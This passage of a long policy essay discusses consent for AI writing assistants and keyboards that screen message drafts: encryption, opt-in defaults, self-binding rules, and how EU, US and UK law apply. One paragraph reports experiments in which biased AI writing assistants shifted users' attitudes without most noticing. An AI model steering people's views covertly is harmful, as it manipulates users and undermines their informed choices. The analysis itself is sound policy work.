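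The notice also has to appear where people will see it. Knodel and colleagues cite research showing that few people read privacy policies, and that reading the policies for all their apps would take hundreds of hours a year. Even a short notice can mislead. When WhatsApp users first opened a chat with Meta's AI, a screen assured them that their "personal messages" stayed private and encrypted. Many could have thought this included their messages to the AI, which Meta does receive. Knodel and colleagues argue that the notice should have said plainly that these messages are not encrypted, that they go to Meta, and that people should leave out anything sensitive.

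### The other person in the conversation

Even if Maria's consent is perfect, she can consent only for herself, and an assistant that reads the whole quarrel also processes her brother's messages. He may have chosen a phone without such an assistant because he doesn't want software analysing them.

Asking everyone would solve this in principle, but unanimous agreement would be hard to get in large groups. If each person has a probability p of agreeing and they decide independently, the chance that all n members agree is pⁿ. With p at 80%, both people in a private chat would agree 64% of the time, while a group of ten would agree only about 11% of the time. One reluctant member could deprive everyone else of the feature. If a majority could decide instead, the software would analyse the messages of people who had refused.

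The consent required should therefore depend on what happens to other people's words. If the software checks only Maria's draft, on her phone, and keeps nothing, her consent should be enough, even if the draft mentions other people. If it also reads recent messages for context, but only on the phone, her brother has less reason to object than if it sent them to a server, though he should at least be able to find out that it reads them. The software should send his words off her phone only if he has agreed.

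Maria could paste her brother's messages into a chatbot herself, and no messaging app can prevent that. Knodel and colleagues reply that this is one person's deliberate act, which may break the other person's trust. An assistant built into the phone or the app routinely exposes everybody's messages in the same way, and the company encouraging this may have promised confidentiality.

### AI assistants and encrypted chats

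Under Knodel and colleagues' definition of end-to-end encryption, nobody except the sender and the recipients may learn anything about what a message contains, not even whether it includes a particular word. A system that sends a company's server only the verdict "abusive" therefore doesn't meet this definition.

Processing on the device is compatible with encryption because the text isn't sent to anyone else. Some cloud services process text inside protected hardware designed to keep out even the company running the service. Knodel and colleagues consider this a real improvement on ordinary servers but not the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption, and they think companies should not call it that. In theory, a server could also run a model on text that stays encrypted. In 2024, one company working on this method put the cost for an average-sized language model at about $5,000 per word.

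Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI assistants in encrypted services should generally be off until the user turns them on. They also want companies to request consent separately, make it easy to withdraw, ask again after a reasonable time, and consider groups as well as individuals. When they assessed Apple's AI features in December 2024, the features met the recommendation on defaults because owners had to switch them on. Sending requests to ChatGPT required a further choice, but it could pass encrypted messages to another company, and a user's permission does not make this compatible with encryption.

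The EFF similarly wants phone makers to let AI in the operating system access encrypted conversations only if users opt in, and to give users an accessible way to turn that access off. This is stricter than a rule about sending data off the phone, because it would also cover an assistant that runs only on the phone.

Taken literally, the demand might seem to rule out ordinary autocorrect, which also processes messages before a chat app encrypts them. A sensible limit would be to exempt simple tools that correct the word someone is typing and keep no record, and to require opt-in for assistants that read the conversation or judge what it means, because they can do much more with the same access. Android Central's *Interactive AI should be more optional. Instead, it's being forced on us* argues similarly, from a phone owner's point of view, that AI with special permissions should be there only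 because the owner asked for it.

### Which form of consent suits which intervention

Opt-in gives the strongest evidence that someone wants a feature, but it may reach very few people. If as few people turned on scam warnings as switched on the signal in Lawenda's data, about 98% would go without them, including many who would have welcomed them. Turning a feature on by default reaches nearly everyone but gives little evidence of what they want. The choice should depend on how much harm the feature can do to someone who never wanted it.

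| Intervention | Suitable arrangement for an adult |
|---|---|
| Withholding a suggestion | Default-on, with a public list and a visible switch |
| Correcting spelling | Default-on, with a visible switch |
| Rewriting a message | Only when the writer asks for it |
| Warning about a likely scam, with a short hold | Default-on, on the device, with a visible switch |
| Warning about tone | A choice without a default, or opt-in |
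| Delaying or blocking a message for the writer's own good | Opt-in for each type of harm, or self-binding |
| Reporting to someone the writer trusts | A separate opt-in that names the recipient |

The table leaves out measures against threats to other people, since the case for those does not depend on the writer's consent.

A visible switch appears where the software acts, as Nextdoor's did, though that one worked for only one post at a time. A keyboard should also offer to turn the feature off permanently, and if someone has dismissed several warnings in a row, it could ask whether to keep showing them.

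Tone warnings suit a choice without a default because people reasonably disagree about them. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) cites research in which people understood their privacy choices less well when the settings were preselected, and preferred to select each one themselves. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports an experiment with cookie notices that favoured refusal. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" cut the odds that people would agree by 53%, and putting an obstacle in the way of agreeing cut them by 62%. Changing the look of the options made no notable difference. A fair question about tone warnings would therefore have no preselected answer, and "yes" and "no" would each take one tap.

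Setup reaches every user, but it may be the wrong time to ask whether they want tone warnings, because people are in a hurry and have not yet seen one. The phone could instead wait until the user has sent the first message that would have triggered a warning, then ask whether they would like warnings like that in future. It would have to check drafts before the user had agreed, but it could do so on the device and store nothing. Anyone who objects even to that should be able to refuse at setup.

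Separate consent for each type of harm lets Maria accept scam warnings and refuse comments on her tone, but it can also become a burden. With four types of harm and five possible responses, the settings page would have 20 switches. Knodel and colleagues warn that too many requests lead to "consent fatigue", in which people stop giving each one proper attention. A simpler design would ask only about the types of harm and start each with a warning that Maria can dismiss. If she noticed that she kept ignoring the warnings, she could then ask for a delay.

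### Binding oneself in advance

Some people want software to stop them later, when they will not want to be stopped. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Maria, while calm, might tell her phone to hold for ten minutes any message she writes to her brother after 11 p.m. She could also set a 24-hour delay on cancelling the rule, so that she can't turn it off in the middle of a quarrel.

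Because Maria consented beforehand, the delay would not be paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, unless her change of mind at midnight cancels that consent. Feinberg's account of voluntary choice gives some reason to favor the decision she made on Sunday afternoon, when she was calm and had time to think. But by midnight she may know something new, for example that her brother is about to sign a contract with the man who cheated her. Mill argued that people should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to give up freedom altogether. A ten-minute hold gives up far less freedom, but the same concern is a reason to keep such rules short and limited, and to let them expire.

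Self-binding also conflicts with the requirement that people can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. If the phone keeps analysing Maria's drafts for a day after she has told it to stop, it is processing them against her present wishes. A rule that depends only on the recipient and the time avoids this problem, because the phone can hold every message to her brother after 11 p.m. without analysing its content. The rule also delays harmless messages such as "Good night", but she knew that when she set it.

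The phone should never delay calls or messages to the emergency services, and it should let her reach her brother at once if there is real danger. It must also make sure that the rule is her own choice. A controlling partner who knows her passcode could use the feature to cut her off from her family. The phone could make this harder to do unnoticed by asking her to confirm the rule on two different days and by clearly showing the rule whenever it holds a message. The two confirmations would also help protect her from setting the rule on impulse.

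None of the experiments described so far tested self-binding, so it is unclear whether people would be grateful the next morning or would just switch to another app. A company could test this with volunteers by randomly assigning half of them to wait 24 hours before cancelling the rule and letting the others cancel at once. If those who had to wait sent fewer messages that they later regretted and were just as willing to renew the rule, the wait would be worth having.

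Maria could even agree to a report in this way, for example by asking her phone to alert her oldest friend if she ever writes that she wants to die. She would have chosen the recipient and the reason, which no pupil under Gaggle's monitoring could do. The phone should still show her each alert first and give her a minute to stop it, since it may have misread a song lyric. Her friend would also have to agree, because an alert could wake her at three in the morning.

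## Which laws apply to keyboards and device assistants

The law also affects whether Maria's phone must get her consent before checking her tone. Few rules mention checks on unsent drafts, so regulators and courts would have to apply laws written for social networks, online shops, cookies and wiretaps. The EU's laws are the most detailed.

| EU law | Whom it binds | Main rule for screening | Maximum fine |
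|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Services that carry or store users' content | Online platforms may not use manipulative design | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses that deal with consumers | No misleading or aggressive practices | Varies by country |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Businesses that deal with consumers | No deceptive or manipulative interfaces | 6% of worldwide turnover |
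| GDPR | Whoever decides why and how to process personal data | A legal basis, and protection by default | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher |
| ePrivacy Directive | Anyone who stores or reads information on a user's device | Consent, with narrow exceptions | Varies by country |
| AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI systems | No harmful manipulation | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher |
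| Digital Markets Act | The largest platform companies, including Apple and Google | Users can change defaults, and rivals get equal access | 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences |

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates intermediaries, which handle content that other people provide. It distinguishes several kinds:

- a mere conduit transmits content, as an internet provider does;
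- a caching service stores content briefly to speed up transmission;
- a hosting service stores content at the user's request, as cloud storage does;
- an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads content to the public, as a social network does.

A keyboard that works entirely on Maria's phone does none of these things. It puts letters into a text box, and the chat app sends them. Also, the DSA covers only services that a company provides at a distance, which may exclude software that never contacts a server. A cloud tone checker does receive Maria's draft, but only to analyse it and return a result, so it doesn't fit the categories well either. No published decision seems to settle the question.

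Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every intermediary to explain in its terms how it restricts users' content, including by algorithm, and to apply those restrictions with due regard for freedom of expression. The Act would therefore require Apple to tell users that its keyboard withholds certain phrases, but only if the keyboard counts as an intermediary.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may cover services linked to a keyboard or assistant even if it does not cover the keyboard itself. A writing assistant that saves a user's documents in an online account is hosting them. An assistant that searches the web may include a search engine, which the DSA regulates separately. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, well above the 45 million at which the European Commission can impose the DSA's strictest duties.

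Even then, Article 25 would not apply, because it binds only online platforms. It bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. The Commission issued its first fine under Article 25 in December 2025, charging X €120 million, partly because X sold blue check marks that looked like proof of identity.

The Commission's 2026 cases also concern platforms. In January it designated WhatsApp as a very large online platform because of its public Channels, but the designation doesn't cover private chats. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* that the Commission criticised TikTok's recommendation system in November. Stanciuc (2026) mentions similar proceedings over Snapchat's design in *Digital Fairness Act*. If Maria writes a post for a WhatsApp channel, Article 25 covers the screen Meta designed but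 probably not the keyboard she types on.

### Consumer law today

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is broader because it covers every industry. It bans practices that mislead or pressure people into a transactional decision, such as buying a phone, that they would not otherwise have made. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, calls the directive a "safety net" beneath the DSA and the AI Act in its statement *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*.

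The directive can apply to software updates long after a sale. In 2020, Apple agreed to pay €25 million in France after the consumer authority found that the company had not told iPhone owners that updates could slow phones with older batteries. The authority treated this as a misleading omission. A company that adds a tone check in an update without announcing it might face a similar complaint.

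But the French case clearly involved economic decisions, since a slow phone may lead its owner to buy a new one. A tone check affects what Maria tells her brother. To use the directive, she would have to connect the check to a decision about a product, for example by showing that she would have bought another phone or stopped using the keyboard.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026, COM(2026) 1100). As a regulation, it would apply directly instead of through 27 national laws. It would cover any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based.

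Article 10 would ban online interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, filling a gap in the DSA. A keyboard maker could no longer avoid such a ban by showing that it isn't a platform.

Article 10 might still not cover some kinds of screening. Its last part refers to people's "economic behaviour", whereas Article 25 of the DSA protects their ability to make free and informed decisions of any kind. The Commission's memorandum also limits the new rules to commercial practices towards consumers. Deceiving Maria into buying a subscription is clearly such a practice, but steering her towards a gentler word might not be.

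As Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the draft clarifies that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision. Maria could then argue that a company hid its tone check to keep her using the keyboard, without having to show that she bought anything.

### The blacklist and repeated requests

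The proposal would also blacklist some designs in all circumstances, so a regulator would not have to prove that they influenced anyone. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, by Dolejš, counts 62 banned practices, ten of them dark patterns. The ten include presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option look like the only one. Stanciuc also lists pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups.

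Several of these practices could appear in the setup of a screening feature. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the blacklist covers repeated attempts to reverse a user's decision. If Maria declines a tone check and the phone asks again every week, that may count. A refusal button labelled "No, I don't care about hurting people" would probably break the rule against presenting refusal as a mistake.

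The rule applies less clearly to the warnings themselves. A warning to reconsider a message is also meant to reverse a decision Maria has made, and she may see several a day. But that decision is about what to say to her brother, so regulators would probably be more willing to treat the request to turn on the feature as a commercial practice than to treat each warning as one.

The Commission could extend the list of dark patterns without a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital interfaces. Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A company could therefore breach Article 29 by offering a required switch but making it hard to find.

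The proposal would also reword the test for vulnerable consumers. Alongside disability, age and credulity, it mentions a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues read this as recognising that anyone's personal situation can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, says that tiredness, loneliness or distress can change how a person responds to commercial pressure. Maria's fury at her brother might impair her judgment, but a court could decide that an ordinary family quarrel is not grave enough. This would matter if the phone offered her a paid "calm writing" plan during the argument.

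### Defaults and AI assistants in the proposal

Article 17 covers addictive features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. Companies would have to let adults switch these features off, but could leave them on by default. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in.

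Commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended the choice by saying that many adults like such features, for example a streak that encourages them to exercise. According to Ströbele Romero, she wants the switch to be very visible. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, fears it will irritate users as cookie banners do. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat, wants the features off by default.

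An ordinary tone check would fall outside Article 17 because it doesn't encourage compulsive use. One that awarded points for gentle messages, as *SpeakSoftly* did, might fall within it if the company added daily streaks. Maria could then switch off the streaks, but Article 17 would not necessarily let her switch off the check. Other parts of the proposal do require protective defaults, such as having in-game currencies start switched off for children unless a parent approves them.

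Articles 26 and 27 contain the rules on AI assistants, and they concern shopping. They cover software that can make decisions and act with legal effect without human intervention. Dolejš describes three levels of autonomy, from which the consumer would have to choose when she first uses such a system:

- she confirms every contract;
- she confirms only certain kinds, for example purchases above a set price;
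- the system makes contracts without asking her.

She could change the level at any time. The definition does not depend on the AI Act's, so it could include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. A tool would also comply with the rules if its owner approved every purchase.

These articles would require Maria to make an active choice before her assistant could buy a train ticket, but not before it screened her messages. The difference is understandable in a consumer law, since a mistaken purchase costs money, but it means the proposal's clearest rules on consent to AI assistants would not cover screening.

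Article 12 could matter if a keyboard company used drafts for advertising. It would ban targeted ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health information. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves this out. If a company inferred from Maria's drafts that she was short of money and showed her loan offers, it might therefore avoid Article 12, though not the other rules on unfair practices.

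### Fines and timing

The European Commission currently coordinates consumer cases but cannot enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). A proposed package would let it investigate widespread infringements and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

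The maximum fines differ by more than the two percentages do, because one percentage applies to worldwide turnover and the other only to turnover in the countries in the case. If a phone maker has a worldwide turnover of €300 billion, with €20 billion of it from those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €18 billion, while a national authority limited to the 4% figure could fine it up to €800 million.

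Before any of this becomes law, the European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text (Foo and Biesemans, 2026, *EU threatens significant fines for unfair online trade practices*). The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. If it entered into force on 1 January 2028, companies would have until 2029 to comply.

Apple and Google opposed the idea before the Commission published its draft. Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, reports that they and other companies told the consultation that existing law already dealt with the harms. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, also notes that the 2005 directive, the DSA, the GDPR and the AI Act already address dark patterns. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits these designs but argues that this hasn't stopped them from spreading. The companies' argument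 is weaker for keyboards, because Article 25 of the DSA doesn't bind a company just because it makes keyboards.

### Who is responsible for a draft under the GDPR

The GDPR probably gives Maria more protection than consumer law, because it applies whether or not she makes an economic decision. Her drafts are personal data if they relate to her or to another identifiable person. The GDPR exempts people's purely personal activities, so Maria doesn't have to comply with it when she writes to her brother, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that processes her draft.

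The main duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data. A company that receives drafts on its server to check their tone is clearly a controller, or is working for one. If the check runs only on Maria's phone, the company that made the software might argue that it is not a controller because it never receives the text.

In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in a case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took during door-to-door visits. It held that the religious community could be a joint controller with its members, even if it had no access to the notes, because it organised and encouraged the visits. A phone maker that decides what a detector looks for and turns it on for everyone also shapes the processing, but it could argue that it only supplies a tool, like the maker of a word processor. The court's reasoning is untested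 for checks that stay on the device.

### Finding a legal basis

A controller needs a legal basis for each purpose. For a tone check, it would probably try one of three.

The company could claim that the tone check is necessary for its contract with Maria. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice said that data processing justified this way must be objectively indispensable to the service. Maria can type without a tone check, so the claim would work only if she had ordered one.

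The company could instead rely on its legitimate interests, or someone else's. It would have to show that the processing is necessary and that Maria's rights don't outweigh those interests, and she could object. The GDPR names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, which would help justify a scam warning. Sending every draft to a server to check for rudeness would be much harder to defend, particularly if a small model on the phone could do the check.

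That leaves consent as the legal basis, under the conditions in the EDPB's guidelines. The company would need a separate basis for processing any messages from her brother.

Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and sexual orientation. A company cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to process such data and would usually need explicit consent. In the Meta case, the court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rules apply to the whole set. A keyboard that uploads every draft will eventually upload one about an illness or a vote, so its maker would very likely have to ask for explicit consent.

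### Protection by default

Article 25 of the GDPR (unrelated to Article 25 of the DSA) requires companies to process by default only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. This requirement covers how much data they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it.

Some features can still be switched on by default. Autocorrect can comply because it needs the word the user is typing. A tone check needs much more text, which is unnecessary if the company describes its purpose as typing, but necessary by definition if it describes its purpose as "respectful communication". Regulators could stop companies from redefining the purpose this way by asking what the user had requested, but none has published a ruling on a tone-checking keyboard.

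### Access to the phone under the ePrivacy rules

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, requires a company to get consent before it stores information on someone's device or accesses information already there. The rule applies even if the information is not personal data. The two exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested.

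France's data protection authority applied this rule to the iPhone in December 2022. It fined Apple €8 million because an older version of iOS used identifiers for advertising in the App Store without first getting consent. The advertising setting was on by default, and users had to go through several steps to turn it off. A tone checker that is on by default and sends drafts to a server would have a similar problem.

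Under EDPB guidelines on Article 5(3), finalised in 2024, an app can use information locally without triggering the access rule as long as nothing leaves the device. The rule may apply if the company later obtains the information, or anything derived from it, over a network. A toxicity score is derived from the user's draft, so a phone maker that receives only the label "abusive" could still need consent.

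The directive also protects communications from interception without the consent of the users concerned. Those users would seem to include Maria's brother if an assistant read his conversation with her in transit. It is unclear whether the rule protects an unsent draft, which isn't yet a communication between them.

These rules may change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to move the device rule into the GDPR where personal data are involved. The proposal would add exceptions for some audience measurement and for the security of a requested service or the device used for it. A companion to the Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1110, would also amend the ePrivacy Directive as part of simplifying consumer rules. Neither proposal contains a general exemption for checking people's drafts.

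### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

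A visible tone warning would not qualify, since Maria can read it and ignore it. The biased assistants in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments come closer to qualifying, because they shifted people's attitudes without most of them noticing. If a company secretly did the same to millions of users, a regulator could argue that the technique was deceptive. The regulator would still have to prove significant harm, and a slightly different opinion on a social issue may not be enough. It would have an easier case against an assistant that steered people in financial trouble towards ruinous loans.

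The Act also bans most emotion recognition based on biometric data at work and in schools. The Commission's guidelines treat the way a person types as biometric data, but not the text itself. An employer's software may therefore infer anger from the words of an email without breaking this ban, but inferring it from the rhythm of the keystrokes could be illegal. The GDPR still applies in both cases.

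### Rival keyboards under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes extra duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. Apple's iOS and Google's Android have been designated services since 2023. The DMA can also cover virtual assistants, though the first designations included none.

A gatekeeper must let users easily change operating system defaults that steer them to its own products. It must also give rivals free and effective access to the features that its own services use. A company could build a keyboard with a better tone check, or none, and ask for the access that Apple's keyboard has. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

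Equal access could give Maria more choice over who screens her writing, but it could also let more companies read it. Gatekeepers may still take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of their systems. Apple would probably use that exception to defend blocking outside keyboards from password fields, but the exception would be harder to use against a request for better swipe typing.

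The duty on defaults doesn't require an off switch for every feature. If Apple built a tone check into its own keyboard, the DMA would help Maria replace the keyboard, but it's untested whether the law would also let her keep the keyboard and remove the check.

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A deceptive practice misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. An unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

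Two older cases resemble default-on screening. In 2009, the FTC acted against the retailer Sears over software that customers installed after being told it would track their "online browsing". The software also recorded information such as bank statements and drug prescriptions, which Sears disclosed only deep in a long licence agreement. In 2017, the television maker Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle charges that it had tracked what people watched on 11 million sets. The feature was on by default and vaguely named "Smart Interactivity". A keyboard maker that called its tone checker "Smart Typing" and uploaded drafts would run a similar risk.

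In February 2026, the FTC's chairman wrote to Apple about reports that Apple News favoured left-leaning sources. He accepted that the FTC can't police a company's political views, but said that suppressing content could break the law if it contradicted the terms of service or consumers' reasonable expectations. The same theory could apply to a keyboard. Apple could respond that choosing suggestions is a form of expression, citing *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects platforms when they curate other people's posts. No court seems to have decided whether that protection extends to predictive text.

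### Wiretap claims and state law

Private lawsuits often rely on wiretap laws. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of electronic communications, but usually allows it if one party consents. Whether the Act covers keystrokes depends on where the software captures them. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), the defendant had attached a recorder to the cable between a keyboard and a computer. A California court dismissed the charge because the signals were only travelling inside one computer, not over a system that affected interstate commerce.

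Software that sends typing elsewhere has led to more legal trouble. Phone owners sued over Carrier IQ, a diagnostic program that phone makers preinstalled and that allegedly captured text messages and web searches. In 2015, a federal judge in California accepted that this could amount to interception, but dismissed the federal wiretap claim against the phone makers because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the makers themselves acquired the messages. The parties later settled for $9 million.

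California's wiretap law generally requires everyone in a conversation to consent, so Maria's brother could bring a claim even if she had agreed. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a judge let a case continue over AI that listened to customer service calls, because Google was allegedly able to use the calls for its own purposes. A cloud tone checker whose terms allow training on users' text might face the same argument. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), a federal appeals court threw out a claim over software that recorded a visitor's activity on a pet shop's website, because she had shown no concrete harm. Private messages to a relative are more sensitive than shopping activity, but neither case concerned drafts.

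California's privacy law treats the contents of texts and emails as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient. People can limit some uses of this data, but they mostly have to opt out. The state also objects when companies make it harder to refuse than to accept. In 2025, the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because Honda's website required two steps to refuse advertising cookies and only one to accept them. A phone that let users turn on a tone check with one tap but hid the option to refuse in a menu could meet the same objection.

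### The United Kingdom

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR and similar rules on access to devices, so a cloud tone checker would raise much the same questions there. Individuals may find it hard to get compensation. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a campaigner sued on behalf of about four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had bypassed a Safari privacy setting to track their browsing. The Supreme Court stopped the claim because he had not tried to prove what harm each person had suffered. A similar mass claim over drafts would face the same obstacle.

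Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide for itself whether a company broke consumer law and to fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Its first investigations included two electrical retailers suspected of automatically opting customers in to paid extras. A free tone check would be a harder case because, as in the EU, an unfair practice must affect a decision about a product. The CMA also designated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms in October 2025, which lets it impose rules on how they treat rivals.

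### An undisclosed list of withheld phrases

Suppose a phone maker's keyboard leaves thousands of phrases out of its suggestions, as Apple's does, and the check runs entirely on the phone. The GDPR and ePrivacy rules cover little of this if the maker never obtains the text. The DSA probably doesn't apply. The AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so a plain list of phrases may fall outside it. Even if the Act did cover the list, a missing suggestion is unlikely to cause significant harm.

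The argument from consumer law is stronger. The maker has left out information about how the keyboard works, and a person who types with her eyes might well have chosen another phone had she known. For most buyers, though, a few missing suggestions would hardly change the decision. Maria could also argue under Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act that when the keyboard changes "Ireland" to "Iceland" without explanation, it deceives her about why the word changed. A regulator might accept this, but the link to her economic behaviour is weak.

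In the United States, the FTC would have to show that the list broke a promise or violated a reasonable expectation. A maker that advertised its keyboard as neutral would face more legal risk than one that said nothing, which gives companies a reason to say little. The list is therefore probably legal in most places. A duty to publish such lists would do more for critics who object to the secrecy than a lawsuit about manipulation would.

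### A default-on cloud tone checker

Suppose an update sends every draft to a server, checks it for rudeness and shows a warning. In the EU, the maker would be taking information from Maria's phone for a service she hadn't requested, so it would need her consent under the ePrivacy rules. If she simply left the default on, that would not count as consent, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Planet49* (2019), a case about a pre-ticked box for cookies. The maker would also need explicit consent for sensitive drafts, and a way to deal with her brother's data.

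The legal status of this design is the least uncertain of the three. It is very likely illegal in the EU unless the maker gets the user's consent first. Calling the feature a safety measure would not remove the need for consent. The result should be similar in the UK.

In the United States, a clear notice when the phone installs the update would weaken a claim of deception, though the FTC could still call the feature unfair if people couldn't turn it off. Wiretap claims would depend on whether a court treats a draft as a communication in transit. The claim would be stronger in California if the assistant also uploaded replies from the person the user was writing to, because those are communications and that person hadn't agreed to the upload.

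### An on-device scam warning

In the third design, the phone compares numbers and phrases with a list of known scams, warns Maria that she is not writing to her bank, and keeps no record. If the GDPR applies, the maker has a good claim that preventing fraud is a legitimate interest, and processing on the phone limits the intrusion. A short, clear, accurate warning should also cause few problems under consumer law. If the maker exaggerated the danger to sell her a security subscription, it could break the existing ban on misleading practices as well as the proposed Article 10.

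Read literally, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive might require Maria's consent for the scam warning, even though nothing leaves her phone. To keep the warning up to date, the maker has to store new scam numbers on her device, and she didn't explicitly request the feature, which came switched on. The security exception in the Digital Omnibus might cover this storage if protecting someone from fraud counts as keeping her device secure. Regulators have little reason to pursue such a case, but a careful maker could ask for her consent with one question during setup.

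The legal position would change if the phone sent its maker a count of how often Maria ignored the warnings. The maker might want this count to measure false alarms, but it would probably need her consent because the count is derived from what she wrote and did. It could instead test the warning on volunteers, or let her choose to report a mistake.

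## Whose standards the software should follow

European and American law mostly governs how a company obtains and uses Maria's drafts. It rarely settles what the software should count as rude, risky or regrettable, so the company usually decides. The company could write one rule for everyone, let each user choose settings, have the software learn from each user's behaviour, or ask people what they would want after thinking it over.

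### One rule from the vendor

With a single rule, every phone applies the same list, threshold or written policy. The company can test the rule before releasing it, outsiders can check it if the company publishes it, and Maria doesn't have to set anything up.

A single standard for all users works well for misspelt words and known scam numbers, where nearly everyone wants the same thing, but badly for tone. If half of a phone maker's customers would rate a phrase at 0.2 for rudeness and the other half at 0.8, the average of 0.5 matches neither group's judgment. The company's own interests can also influence the standard, as the entry "iMessage isn't working" on Apple's phrase list suggests.

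*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment that compares a single filter with personal ones, using hate speech ratings from many people. The single filter applies a policy based on everyone's combined judgements, as a large social network might. The personal filters take their thresholds from individuals' ratings on dimensions such as emotional tone and respectfulness. The researchers expected personal filters to match people's preferences better, especially those of very strict and very lenient raters.

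Personal filters will almost always do better on the ratings used to set their thresholds, so a fair comparison needs new ratings. Even if a filter matched a person's new ratings well, that would only show what they think of other people's comments, not what they want done with their own drafts.

### Settings that users choose

A keyboard could let Maria decide what it flags and how strictly. For example, she could choose to be warned about insults but not about swearing. She knows her family better than any company does, and the company would not have to monitor her behaviour to find out what she wants.

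But most people leave settings alone, so they would still get the vendor's rule. Settings can also be hard to understand. Maria can't tell from a slider that runs from "relaxed" to "strict" whether "Dad called me a bastard and I can't stop crying" would set off a warning. The company could instead show her ten invented messages, ask which of them should trigger a warning, and set the threshold from her answers.

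*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) tested personal control with readers. Its browser extension, DIY-MOD, changes the parts of a post that a user finds distressing and leaves the rest readable. People who used it to browse Reddit feeds felt more in control and could safely engage with posts they would otherwise have avoided. Like the Nextdoor trials, this study concerned what people read, so it is weaker evidence for settings that screen drafts.

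### Preferences learned from behaviour

The software could also work out Maria's preferences from what she does. If she always dismisses warnings about swearing, the keyboard stops showing them, and if she accepts polite rewrites, it offers more. She doesn't have to set anything up, and the software can adapt as her preferences change.

The trouble is that people often accept things in a hurry. Suppose Maria is rushed 70% of the time and then accepts 90% of the rewrites she is offered. The rest of the time she reads them properly and accepts 40%. Her overall acceptance rate is:

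0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

The software would record that she likes three rewrites in four, although she would accept only two in five if she always read them. It would then offer more rewrites. If it also learned her style from the messages she sends, it would be learning partly from its own sentences. Röttger and colleagues found a similar gap between what writers object to in AI text and what they choose.

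The same method fails in the opposite direction with warnings. Maria is most likely to dismiss a warning when she is furious, so the keyboard would learn not to warn her late at night in chats with her brother. Those may be the warnings she would appreciate most the next day.

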